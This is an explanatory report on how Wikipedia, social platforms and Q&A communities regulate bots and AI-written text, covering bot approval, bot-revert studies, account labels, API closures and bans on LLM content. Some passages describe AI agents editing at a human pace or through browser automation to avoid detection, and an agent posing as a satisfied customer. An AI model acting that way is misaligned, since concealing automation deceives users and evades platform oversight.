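Even a low error rate matters to the person whose edit is wrongly reverted. Jeffrey Nickerson, who has studied Wikipedia's bots, told GCN (2020) that being corrected by a machine can be unpleasant, though bots can also be diplomatic. Research by Halfaker and Geiger, summarised by reframetech, found that the share of newcomers acting in good faith stayed the same over the years, while the share whose edits were reverted rose rapidly. The reverts often came within seconds and probably discouraged some newcomers from returning.

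The German Wikipedia doesn't let bots revert people's edits without a human decision. Volunteers there use Huggle, a tool that picks out suspicious edits for a person to judge. The German edition has also struggled to keep its editors, so requiring a human decision does not seem to solve that problem. Huggle users replied to only 7% of the queries they received about their reverts, which suggests that a human decision doesn't guarantee an explanation either.

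### People who edit like bots

Wikipedia also applies its standards for bots to people who edit very fast. Anyone who makes high-speed or large-scale edits that go against consensus, or that contain errors an attentive person would have avoided, must stop or risk a block, whether they used a bot, a script or no tool at all. The Bot Approvals Group can require someone who uses a semi-automated tool to apply for approval as if the tool were a bot.

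The rule also considers quality, whereas Usenet's Breidbart Index counted only copies. Under the policy, editing quickly, particularly for a short time, is not disruptive in itself, so an editor may carefully fix 200 broken links in an evening.

This saves administrators from having to prove that an account is a bot, which readers of the Argic posts on Usenet never managed to do. It helps less when a program edits slowly.

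### Did the bots fight each other?

A study of all 1,601 bots on Wikipedia, reported by Digital Trends, found that they accounted for about 10% of activity. A 2017 study suggested that bots working on the same articles interfered with one another on a large scale.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, examined edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. They counted reverts, which undo someone else's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. Over the decade, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other humans three times on average. Bots averaged 185 such reverts on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German. Some exchanges went on for years. The researchers suggested that bot operators had no formal way to coordinate with one another.

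Bots make far more edits than people do, which makes the averages look more dramatic than they are. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans', as Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between languages, and the researchers believed it had ended after 2013, when Wikidata took over those links. An interviewer for the Oxford Internet Institute said Wikipedia had responded that it knew of the problem and considered it minor.

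Geiger and Halfaker objected that bots reverting each other are usually not in conflict. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, and had edited the encyclopedia for more than ten years, so they had an interest in its reputation but also knew what the bots were for. Their main example was Addbot, which deleted redundant links with everyone's agreement. In March 2013, it undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks, which by the earlier study's method would have been the largest bot fight ever recorded.

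Many other apparent fights began when people changed an article's title. Suppose an old title, A, redirects readers to an article called B, and an editor renames that article to C. Readers who look up A now have to pass through B to reach C, so a bot changes A to point directly to C. If another editor later restores the title B, a second bot points A back to B. The second bot has reverted the first, although both were doing the same job. In one such case, on relations between Japan and the United States, the two bots ran identical code.

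To find out how common such cases were, they collected reverts between bots in seven language editions up to 2016 and sorted them by the bots' edit summaries. Of about 562,000 reverts in articles, 95.8% concerned redirects or links between languages. In 94% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never responded. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflicts, and no more than 4% on their most cautious assumptions.

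Some of the real conflicts lasted a long time. Mathbot and FrescoBot disagreed over how to format links in lists of mathematicians, and reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed, probably because the result looked the same to readers. In July 2016, Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT reached 41 reverts on one article in four days. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead web pages to references, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead, and AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage. Several editors complained, and Cyberbot II's operator switched it off, fixed the bug and posted an explanation.

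The reply is convincing about what most of the reverts meant, but its 0.5% figure counts only cases in which the same two bots clashed more than once on a page within a limited time. It excludes a faulty bot that damaged thousands of pages once each without the other bot responding. The edit summaries are not wholly reliable either, since Cyberbot II labelled its deletions "Rescuing 1 sources". Still, Wikipedia's editors had already identified and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found.

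### Why the system suits simple bots better than LLMs

Approval works when a bot's trial edits are a good guide to its later ones. Addbot did much the same thing to every article, so anyone who checked a few dozen of its edits could be fairly confident about the next hundred thousand. Its narrow task also limited the kinds of mistake it could make. If something did go wrong, every edit was on public record, anyone could undo it, and editors knew whom to contact.

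A bot that uses an LLM to write or rewrite articles fails the first of these conditions. Each article has a different subject and different sources, and the same instruction can produce different text each time, so fifty good trial edits are much weaker evidence that the fifty-first will be good. Nearly all of the bot's edits are also context-sensitive, and the policy normally forbids bots from making such edits without supervision.

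The exception for vandalism would be hard to extend to bots that write article text. The operators of ClueBot NG can measure its error rate because thousands of people can label edits as vandalism or not. Checking whether a new paragraph fairly represents its sources requires reading them. The paragraph is as easy to undo as any other edit, but someone has to notice the error first, and a fluent sentence that misreports a book doesn't look wrong on the page the way a broken reference does.

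None of this rules out all use of AI. ClueBot NG already uses machine learning, and an LLM that only sorted edits for a person to review might well pass a trial. But a guideline adopted in March 2026 bars LLM-generated text from articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*), so the operator of a bot that added such text could hardly claim consensus for its task.

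An LLM-based bot can meet the remaining conditions, a public record of its edits and a known operator, if its operator applies for approval and uses a marked account. But an operator who expects a refusal has little reason to apply, and an AI agent can edit at a human pace to avoid the speed that usually reveals a bot. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, editors disagreed in March 2026 about whether the rule on bot-like editing covered an agent of that name, which had edited at a human pace. The agent was open about what it was, but the editor who blocked it told ForkLog that others have an incentive to conceal themselves because disclosure would lead to a ban.

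## Registration and labels for automated accounts on social platforms

Wikipedia's volunteers can discuss bots one at a time because there are relatively few of them. Reddit has far more. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, reported that developers had registered more than 14,000 apps and bots with Reddit by the end of September. Large social platforms mostly control bots through the API they use to post, and several also require a label on the account.

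### How a platform controls bots through its API

An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that a site accepts from programs. A program can post by sending a command through the API instead of loading the page, typing and clicking as a person would.

On most platforms, a developer who wants to run a bot, such as one that posts a town's weather forecast every morning, first registers it, says what it will do and accepts the platform's terms. The platform then issues a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The bot sends the key with every request, so the platform can tell which bot is posting and who registered it. If the bot breaks the terms, the platform can cancel the key, and the bot can no longer post through the API.

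The key also lets the platform count a bot's requests and enforce a rate limit, a cap on how many it may make in a given time. Once the bot reaches the limit, the server returns an error until the period ends. These limits mainly protect the servers, so they tend to be generous. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has given each account 35,000 points a day and deducted three for each new post, so a bot that did nothing else could publish 11,666 posts a day. That limit would not stop a bot from posting twenty separate copies of one advertisement, which on Usenet was enough to allow anyone to cancel them.

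X's developer guidelines prohibit registering the same bot several times to get around a rate limit. They also prohibit automation that bypasses the API, such as a program that controls a web browser and clicks buttons as a person would. Such a program needs no API key that X could cancel, so X must first notice that the account is automated. X threatens permanent suspension for this kind of automation.

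### Labels on X, Discord, Mastodon and Bluesky

Platforms differ in who applies the label and in how much they insist on it.

| Platform | Who applies the label | Is it compulsory? | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | The operator | Yes, for bots that use the API | X can hide the account's posts from search, suspend it or end its API access |
| Discord | Discord, automatically | Yes, and the operator can't remove it | An unlabelled bot must be using a personal account, which Discord can close |
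| Mastodon | The operator | Depends on the server | The server's administrator can restrict or suspend the account |
| Bluesky | The operator | No, but Bluesky encourages it | Little, unless the bot breaks another rule |
| Reddit | Reddit, after the operator registers or after its own staff or systems identify the bot | Yes | Reddit can ask for registration or proof that a person is present, and restrict or ban the account |

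Twitter, which became X in 2023, began to introduce its "Automated" label in February 2022. According to Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots* (2022), the label was required for bots that used the API to post tweets no human had written, such as weather reports or share prices. The operator turns on the label in the bot's settings, which also links the bot to a human-run account that X shows to readers. The bot's profile must also name its operator. Readers therefore know where to complain, but X doesn't require real names, so the linked account may reveal little about who runs it.

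X's documents aren't fully consistent about the label for automated accounts. X's help page *About automated account labels* cites the automation rules as the source of the labeling requirement, but X's *Automation rules* (2026), last updated in April, don't mention labels. The help page also still describes the label as an invitation-only test. Only the developer guidelines state the requirement in full, so someone who read just the automation rules could violate the requirement without knowing.

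The automation rules cover what a bot may do in much more detail. A bot may post earthquake alerts or repost other people's messages, but it may not like posts. It may reply only to people who have shown that they want a reply, and only once per interaction. It must stop when they ask. X forbids automated replies based on keyword searches alone, which would have ruled out the Serdar Argic posts on Usenet, assuming that a program wrote them.

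A bot that uses AI to write its replies also needs X's written approval before it runs. X decides on these requests privately, so other users can't question the operator beforehand, as they can on Wikipedia.

Discord, a chat service made up of communities called servers, gives bots a separate type of account. A developer registers the bot and receives a key, but the bot can't join a server until someone who manages that server adds it and approves the permissions it requests. Discord puts a label reading "APP" (formerly "BOT") next to the bot's name on its messages.

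Discord checks bots more strictly as they spread. Since 2020, a bot that has reached 100 servers can't join more until Discord verifies it, which includes checking the developer's identity. In 2022, Discord also began requiring verified bots to get permission to read most messages in their servers. A bot made for a few friends needs neither verification nor this permission.

Discord also forbids people to automate their personal accounts, a practice known as self-botting. The ban covers a program that replies "I'm asleep" overnight as well as one that sends spam, so Discord doesn't have to decide how much automation a personal account may have before it needs a label. The rule doesn't make self-bots easier to detect, since they look like ordinary members.

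On Mastodon, as on Usenet, many independent administrators run servers that exchange posts. A bot's operator can tick a box in the account's settings to show a bot label on its profile. The software doesn't check whether the operator has told the truth. Each administrator decides whether to require the label, and can suspend a bot that lacks it. Administrators of other servers can block the bot or its whole server if they think its home administrator is too lenient.

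Operators on Bluesky likewise add the label themselves. In its developer guidance, Bluesky also asks that a bot reply only to people who have mentioned it. Independent groups can label other people's accounts, including bots whose operators haven't disclosed them, but a group's labels appear only to users who subscribe to them.

### Bots on Reddit before the label

For most of Reddit's history, anyone with an account could get an API key within minutes. Reddit largely let each subreddit decide which bots to allow, as r/MealPrepSunday did with its exception for bots of "exceptional value". Some bots became part of everyday use, such as RemindMeBot, which would message a user two weeks after they wrote "!RemindMe 2 weeks" under a post. AutoModerator, which removes posts that match patterns chosen by moderators, began as one user's bot before Reddit built it into the site.

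Labelling was a matter of custom, and an unlabelled bot looked like any other user. AutoModerator's comments typically ended with the words "I am a bot, and this action was performed automatically", and many operators added something similar.

In April 2023, Reddit announced it would charge some users of its API. According to Fortune (2023), its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said access would stay free for researchers and for developers who improved the site, for instance with moderation bots. The charges fell mainly on companies that collected large amounts of data and on developers of alternative Reddit apps. The price was 24 cents per thousand requests. Christian Selig, who developed the Apollo app, estimated that it would cost him about $20 million a year, or roughly seven billion requests a month at that price.

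On 12 June, thousands of Reddit communities began a two-day shutdown in protest, according to Michigan Public's *Thousands of Reddit communities 'go dark' in protest of new developer fees* (2023). Two popular apps, Apollo and Reddit Is Fun, announced that they would close at the end of the month. Fortune (2023) reported that moderation bots would keep their free access.

Apollo's users wrote their own posts and decided when to send them, so it was not a bot. But it depended on the same API as bots, so a change to the API affected both, and some moderators lost an app they used to do their work by hand. A platform can't assume that everything arriving through its API is automated.

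Reddit tightened access to its API again in November 2025. According to Postpone, which sells software for scheduling posts, developers could no longer create their own API keys and needed Reddit's approval for each application. Postpone also said that over the previous eighteen months Reddit had increasingly removed posts sent through the API, reduced their reach or hidden the accounts that sent them. Postpone changed its product so that customers published each post themselves in Reddit's app, which took about twenty seconds.

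### The [App] label

Huffman announced the label in the "name tags" post of 25 March 2026, telling users that if they saw it, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". According to Social Media Today, Reddit had promised clearer labelling in response to the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview.

A notice to developers gave the details, which Help Net Security reported. Reddit had already been labelling posts and comments from apps on its Developer Platform, a service on which developers build bots and other programs to run inside Reddit. From 31 March, it moved the label to account profiles and extended it to bots that ran elsewhere. There are two versions:

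- **Developer Platform App** marks an account whose program runs on Reddit's own platform.
- **App** marks any other permitted bot that its operator has registered or that Reddit has identified.

On the day of the notice, Reddit began contacting the accounts it had identified as bots. It asked all operators to register, including those it had not contacted, so that it would know how to reach them. Those who registered before the end of June might qualify for a payment if they moved their bots to the Developer Platform.

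Reddit can label a bot without any action by its operator, whereas X leaves labeling to the operator. Reddit's label is only for bots that follow the rules. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit describing those outside its Developer Platform as "other non-violating automated accounts". Reddit removes spam bots even if they are registered.

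The label also doesn't show whether a bot uses AI or how closely a person supervises it. RemindMeBot, which sends a standard message, and a bot that uses an LLM to argue about politics would both be labeled as apps.

### Accounts that don't need the label

A person who pastes a ChatGPT reply into Reddit doesn't need a label for automated accounts, since no bot is involved. Help Net Security reported that Reddit chose to check whether accounts belong to people, and treats AI tools as part of how those people communicate.

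If Reddit labelled accounts that post LLM-generated text, someone who used an LLM once to translate a post would get the same label as a program that posts all day, and readers might dismiss everything else that person wrote. Reddit would also have to judge where the text came from, whereas its existing label depends only on how the account operates.

Scheduled posts are harder to classify. If a shop owner writes an announcement on Monday and schedules a program to submit it on Friday, the account isn't automated by the definition of a bot used here, because a person decided on that particular post. The account may still look automated to Reddit if the post arrives through the API. When the label was announced, Postpone's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on Automated Accounts* (2026) told users of scheduling tools to pay attention.

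Reddit recommends a separate account for automation because the label covers the whole account. If a moderator ran a small script from a personal account, comments the moderator typed by hand would also appear to come from a machine.

### From open API to Reddit's own platform

In August 2026, Reddit announced that outside apps would have to move to the Developer Platform. It said at the time that it would "continue to support limited public API access", and that nothing would close that year. Eight weeks later it set an end date. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, set out the timetable:

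- **31 October 2026:** Reddit stops accepting new requests for access to the public API.
- **12 January 2027:** It begins to cut off apps whose developers have neither registered nor answered its messages.
- **March 2027:** It closes the public API to everyone else, except partners with written agreements.

Kin Lane, who writes about APIs, tried to get a Reddit API key in the last week of October. Lane wanted only to search a few subreddits for developers, not to post, and published the result in *Reddit Closed Its API* (Lane, 2026).

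Reddit says the move is meant to reduce automated abuse and scraping, the mass copying of posts by programs. It also gives Reddit more control over bots that post. A bot that uses an ordinary API runs on its operator's computer, so Reddit sees only its requests. Reddit hosts the bots on its Developer Platform, so it can examine their code or stop them from running. In *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), The Next Web expected all the automation that Reddit trusts to end up there.

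This is closer to Wikipedia's system of approval than to the old API, though a company makes the decisions. It is also more work for operators, because many moderation bots are written in Python, a language the Developer Platform doesn't run, so someone has to rewrite them. Reddit offers $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move. Its $1 million fund would cover 1,000 apps, about one in fourteen of those registered by September.

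Some operators have lost interest in bots that communities still use. In its October changelog, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit asked moderators to contact it if they didn't know who maintained a bot they relied on. Unless someone takes over such a bot, it will stop working when its access ends, even if it has never broken a rule.

### Operators who don't register

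The main weakness of registration is that only honest operators register. A label doesn't hurt RemindMeBot, because its users already know that it's a bot. But if a company's employee runs an AI agent that poses as a satisfied blender owner, a label would expose the lie, so the employee has good reason not to register it.

The usual reply is that registration makes the remaining bots easier to punish. Before Reddit introduced the label, it might have had to show that an undeclared bot was spamming or manipulating votes. Now it can act if the operator ignores a request to register, and an operator who has received that request can't claim not to know the rule.

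Registration can also make enforcement more accurate. Suppose Reddit's software flags 1,000 accounts as automated, of which 600 are useful bots, 300 are spam bots and 100 are people who post unusually fast. Banning all of them would mostly harm accounts that had done nothing wrong. If 550 of the useful bots register, Reddit can set them aside, and the share of spam bots among the remaining accounts rises from 30% to 67%. But the share of people also rises, from 10% to 22%. A platform that punishes unregistered accounts more readily therefore needs to give people a way to show that they aren't bots, and Reddit lets them verify that a person is present.

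In September 2026, Reddit stopped recommending posts and comments from accounts that it had asked to register or verify and that had done neither, according to Releasebot's copy of the changelog. This is milder than a ban, so applying it by mistake does less damage. But the account can still post, and anyone who opens the thread can read what it wrote. An agent that replies in existing threads would probably lose less from this penalty than one that relies on its own posts reaching people's feeds.

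The reply works only if the platform can recognise an undeclared bot. The example above assumes that the software flagged the 300 spam bots, but an agent that controls a browser and posts a few times a day may never be flagged. Closing the public API doesn't directly affect such an agent, because it never needed a key, but it creates work for operators who followed the rules. Some of them could switch to browser automation as a result, and Reddit would then no longer be able to identify their bots.

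It's also too early to credit the label with reducing spam. Reddit reported in July that users had seen about 20% less spam, but that figure compared January to March 2026 with the previous three months, and the new labels appeared only on March 31.

Readers may also take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the post. If they come to expect labels on bots, they may trust an undeclared bot more than they did before.

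The Zurich experiment shows how a labeling rule could miss the kind of case that prompted it. The researchers said they had reviewed each LLM-written comment by hand before it was posted. If they did, it's debatable whether the accounts were automated at all. The researchers probably wouldn't have registered them anyway, because a label would have told participants what the researchers meant to conceal.

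Reddit is also testing a restriction that doesn't depend on registration. In October 2026, it began making some users wait twelve hours if they had posted much the same thing in too many communities. Like Usenet's Breidbart Index, the restriction applies to people and programs alike.

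## Community rules against AI-written text

Account labels don't cover text that people paste in from ChatGPT, so many communities have made separate rules for such text. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, introduced one of the first such rules, five days after ChatGPT's release.

### Stack Overflow and the cost of checking

Volunteers answer questions on Stack Overflow, and readers vote on the answers. Upvotes earn the author reputation points, which appear next to their name. When ChatGPT came out, people began pasting questions into it and posting whatever came back. Within days they had posted thousands of these answers.

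Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022. They explained that these answers were too often wrong but usually looked as if they might be right, and that many of the people posting them couldn't check them or didn't try. Someone who knew the subject had to read each answer closely to find any mistakes, and the site had too few such volunteers to keep up.

If an answer takes 30 seconds to generate and post but ten minutes to check, one person can post twenty answers in ten minutes and leave other people with more than three hours of work. Before ChatGPT, writing a wrong answer took some effort, which limited how many anyone would write. Wrong answers also tended to look worse. A beginner's explanation was often short or confused, which gave readers a reason to be careful, whereas ChatGPT could describe a nonexistent function as clearly as a real one.

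Stack Overflow's ban let moderators delete an answer because ChatGPT had written it, even if the answer was correct. But they now had to decide whether ChatGPT had written it, and a dispute with the company over how they did so led to a moderators' strike in 2023. The moderators had called the ban temporary, but it became a standing policy, which also forbids using AI to reword an answer.

### What the bans changed on Stack Exchange

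Stack Overflow is the largest member of Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities. Eighteen of these communities had banned AI-generated answers by April 2023. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the communities without a ban to estimate the bans' effects.

The researchers matched 15 of the communities that introduced a ban with 85 that did not, on features such as age, subject area and number of questions per day, and compared how the two groups changed between 30 November 2022 and 8 April 2023. They needed the second group because ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and drawing people away from sites of this kind, so simply comparing each community before and after its ban would be misleading. For instance, if questions fell by 2% in communities with a ban and by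 15% in the others, the estimated effect of the ban would be a rise of about 13%.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For an outcome *y* in community *i* and week *t*, the model is:

$$y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{Ban}_{it} + x_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*Ban* equals 1 in weeks when the community has a ban and 0 otherwise. The term *xᵢ* accounts for lasting differences between communities, and *θₜ* accounts for anything that affects all of them in the same week, such as a holiday. The coefficient *β₁* is the estimated effect of the ban after these adjustments.

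| Communities | Questions per week | Answers per question | Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 13% more | No significant change | 3.3 percentage points fewer |
| Science and technology | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Other subjects | About 22% more | No significant change | 6.7 percentage points fewer |

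On Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. The share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from about 17%, a drop of roughly one-fifth. In communities on subjects other than science and technology, the drop was about one-third.

To find out why, the researchers had two people rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions from across the network on a scale of 1 to 5. The number of questions rose only in communities where ChatGPT scored poorly, presumably because people there valued a promise of human answers more. Quick solutions became rarer only where ChatGPT scored well, because the ban had taken away a useful tool. Outside science and technology, questions also became longer and more subjective after a ban, so they may have taken longer to answer.

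An accepted answer satisfied the person who asked, but it may still be wrong. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT because its mistakes were convincing. The drop in quick solutions could mean that people lost useful help or that they accepted fewer convincing mistakes, and the study doesn't show which.

The study also provides little evidence about Stack Overflow itself, which was almost certainly not among the fifteen communities sampled. The busiest of those received about 525 questions in its busiest week, whereas Stack Overflow was receiving thousands a day. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Wang and Zheng, who found that both questions and answers fell after the ban, using data mostly from Stack Overflow.

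The combined result for all communities also depends on the statistical method. With an alternative method designed for policies that start at different times, the effects were significant only outside science and technology. The data end in April 2023. The researchers noted that LLMs were then poor at careful reasoning, and expected the difference between subjects to shrink as LLMs improved. They have improved a great deal since, so a ban introduced today might also slow down answers about programming.

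The bans seem to have reduced AI-written answers. Detection software flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as very likely AI-generated. Before the bans, the rate was similar in communities that later adopted one and those that didn't. Afterwards, it fell sharply in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others. Some of the fall may reflect better-hidden AI use, since people who kept using ChatGPT had a new reason to disguise it.

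### How common the rules are on Reddit

Few subreddits have rules about AI, but they are more common among the largest. Lloyd and colleagues collected subreddit rules in July 2023 and November 2024. Of the 227,737 English-language subreddits they found both times, the share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of these subreddits, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

The overall figure is low partly because more than two thirds of the communities published no rules. About 4% of those with rules had one about AI in November 2024. The number of communities with rules grew by 8% between the two dates, while the number with AI rules more than doubled. These counts are two years old, and the share has probably risen since.

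The researchers also sorted 4,458 AI rules from the second collection by what they required. A rule could fall into more than one group, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55% | "AI-generated content of any kind is forbidden" |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24% | No AI fan art unless a person has edited it substantially |
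| Permits some AI content | 19% | AI recipes in the salsa community, under certain conditions |
| Requires disclosure | 18% | The title must state that AI made the picture, and with which service |
| Requires AI content | 1% | "Only post images generated by Ai, that's it" |

The last row amounts to about fifty rules, in communities that exist to share AI-generated work.

Reddit communities give different reasons for their rules than Stack Overflow does. Fewer than 1% of the Reddit rules mention inaccuracy. About 13% mention low quality, 12% inauthentic content and 11% lack of effort. Another 3% mention ethics. A community about Hayao Miyazaki's films, for example, pointed to his opposition to AI. At least four in ten rules give none of the reasons the researchers listed.

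This is probably because most of the rules are not mainly about text. More than half mention images or art, and only 6.6% mention text specifically, although a ban on "AI-generated content" covers both. Communities about art and celebrities made up almost a third of communities with AI rules but only 6% of those without. The same "No AI" rule can be meant to keep faked photographs of an actor out of a fan community or unreliable answers off a programming site.

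Communities where people support one another were less likely to have a rule about AI, although their members presumably want to hear from real people. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that moderators usually write a rule after something has gone wrong. A small support group doesn't need a written rule if everyone already assumes that posts should be personal. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how strongly communities feel about AI-written text.

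Reddit's history suggests that many AI rules will stay, although researchers have suggested that they might disappear if AI use became too common to mention. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) followed the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and found that communities added rules easily but seldom removed them. The study didn't count AI rules separately, but rules against off-topic and low-effort posts, which many AI rules resemble, changed the least. Rules about enforcement changed the most.

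### How the English Wikipedia reached a ban

The English Wikipedia took about seven months to go from deleting the worst AI-written articles to banning AI-written text from articles altogether.

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, editors allowed administrators to skip it when an LLM had obviously written an article and nobody had checked the result, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. One volunteer who reviewed new articles had complained of a constant flood of terrible drafts. The new rule made them quicker to remove, but if an administrator wasn't sure the rule applied, the article could stay up for a week while editors discussed it. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer project to clean up AI text, called the rule a "band-aid".

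The next step was a guideline of 24 November 2025, under which editors should not use LLMs to "generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", although it described LLMs as potentially useful (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wikipedia summarised the rule as "Don't do it" in a box at the top of its guideline on writing articles with large language models.

The short guideline prohibited using an LLM to write a whole new article, but not to add ten paragraphs to an existing one. A proposal for a fuller version failed, although the discussion showed support for something similar.

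Lebleu then proposed a replacement, which editors accepted on 20 March 2026. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, complaints to administrators were increasingly about LLMs, and editors were overwhelmed. Lebleu was also worried about AI agents after the TomWikiAssist case and told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which took the figure from 404 Media. This fits Adair's description of a discussion among more than 40 editors. The majority was large, but few of the site's many contributors voted, so others may object later, as they did to HagermanBot.

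The new guideline prohibits using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content", because the resulting text often violates Wikipedia's main content policies. These require articles to be neutral, rely on sources that readers can check and contain no original research. An LLM can break the sourcing requirement even when it cites a real source, because the source may not support the statement. The Wiki Education Foundation, which trains new editors, spot-checked its participants' citations in 2025, according to its article *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. It now advises them not to paste in AI text, which often fails such checks.

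Alex Lum, an Australian Wikipedia administrator, gave Information Age another reason. AI companies train their models on Wikipedia, and chatbots look things up in it. If an LLM invents a fact and an editor puts it in an article, other LLMs may repeat it, which makes it look better established than it is.

The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline. The version in force on 22 March allowed an LLM to suggest "refinements". Within days, editors narrowed this to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). An editor could reasonably call a smoother or better organised paragraph a refinement, but hardly a basic copyedit.

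David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but didn't think it was strict enough. Hannah Clover, named Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, praised the rule for being simple and clear.

### German Wikipedia and Hacker News

The German Wikipedia had adopted a broader ban a month earlier. It covers text that an LLM has created or edited, both in articles and on discussion pages, and editors who repeatedly break it can be blocked permanently. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reported that the proposal passed by 208 votes to 108 on 15 February 2026. Some opponents argued that a decision this far-reaching should need a two-thirds majority. The proposal received 65.8%, three votes short.

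The exceptions resemble the English ones. Editors may use AI to correct spelling and grammar, to translate articles from other editions if they check the translation fully, and to do research if they evaluate the material themselves. They may not copy an LLM's suggested phrasing or cite outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated. heise online's *German-language Wikipedia considers comprehensive AI ban* pointed out that the citation rule could cause trouble with scientific papers, since many reputable journals let authors use LLMs if they disclose it.

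The Spanish edition is stricter still, with no exceptions for either polishing or translation, according to Dataconomy.

The German debate was largely about two objections. One was that editors should judge an article by its quality, not by how it was produced. If a paragraph is accurate, neutral and well sourced, readers lose nothing because an LLM wrote it. This is hard to dispute in principle, but it assumes that somebody has checked the paragraph. Reviewers have some reason to trust text before checking it if an editor read the sources and wrote it, but if the editor only generated it, the reviewers may be the first people to compare it with its sources. A rule against LLM-written text keeps out text that would need this full check, but it also keeps out some good paragraphs.

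The other objection was about enforcement. One voter called the ban "well-intentioned" but unenforceable without methods of detection and a procedure for using them. The policy partly reflects this problem, since it allows blocks only on very clear evidence. The English Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models also requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone is punished, because some people naturally write like an LLM.

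A careful person who breaks either rule will therefore often get away with it. The rules are still useful because many people will follow a rule once they know about it. The fall in AI-written answers on Stack Exchange suggests that a ban can work without perfect detection. Like bot registration, a ban works least well on people with something to hide, such as a company editing the article about itself.

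Even some supporters of the German ban thought it went too far by covering discussion pages. A mistake there doesn't mislead readers of the encyclopedia, and an editor with weak German might need help to take part. But other editors have to read and answer what is posted there, and they lose time when somebody uses an LLM to write a thousand words defending a minor edit.

The guidelines of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, prohibit generated or AI-edited comments because the site is for conversation between humans.

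This reason will last longer than Stack Overflow's, which was that ChatGPT's programming answers in 2022 were too often wrong. That objection weakens as models improve, but the case for conversation between people doesn't depend on the error rate. Someone who asks what it is like to leave a job at a large company wants to hear from a person who has done it, and an LLM hasn't, however accurately it summarizes other people's experiences.

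### Where assistance becomes generation

Most of these rules allow some help from an LLM, so they have to distinguish assistance from generation. Three common cases are correcting grammar, translating, and rewriting an LLM's draft by hand. Wikipedia treats them roughly as follows.

| What the editor does | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Has an LLM correct grammar in the editor's own text | Allowed, if the editor reviews the changes | Allowed |
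| Has an LLM translate an article from another edition | Allowed, if someone skilled in both languages checks it | Allowed, if someone checks it fully |
| Rewrites an LLM's draft by hand | Unclear | Unclear |

Correcting grammar is the easiest use of an LLM to defend. If an editor writes "the results was published in 2019" and an LLM changes "was" to "were", the facts and nearly all the words are still the editor's. Wikipedia's non-binding advice essay on large language models treats basic copyediting as a different activity from rewriting, and therefore as hardly an exception to the ban.

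Wikipedia's guideline warns that an LLM may do more than the editor asked and change a sentence's meaning. For example, it might shorten "The drug may have reduced pain in some patients" to "The drug reduced pain in patients", which the source might not support. The editor can guard against this by comparing the two versions and accepting changes one at a time. This is practical when there are six changes in a paragraph, but if the LLM has changed every sentence, checking the result is nearly as much work as writing it.

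Hacker News's written rule doesn't make this exception, since a comment corrected by an LLM is AI-edited. Readers are unlikely to notice a corrected verb, so in practice the rule probably applies mostly to heavier editing.

Translation is a harder case because the LLM chooses every word of the new text. It is acceptable because there is an original to compare it with. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires the sources to support the translated text. An editor may keep a raw translation in a personal or draft area while working on it, but must immediately tag it as needing review by a person skilled in both languages.

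A Brazilian editor translating an article from the Portuguese edition can meet these conditions only if their English is good, though editors with poor English need the LLM more. Someone who can't write a paragraph in English may not notice when the translation differs in meaning from the Portuguese.

The exception is also limited to articles from other editions of Wikipedia. If the Brazilian editor writes a new paragraph in Portuguese and asks an LLM to translate it into English, there is no existing article to translate, and producing a whole paragraph in another language seems to go well beyond a basic copyedit, so the guideline, read literally, forbids it. Yet the editor may have read every source and written every sentence, unlike someone who translates an existing article without knowing the subject.

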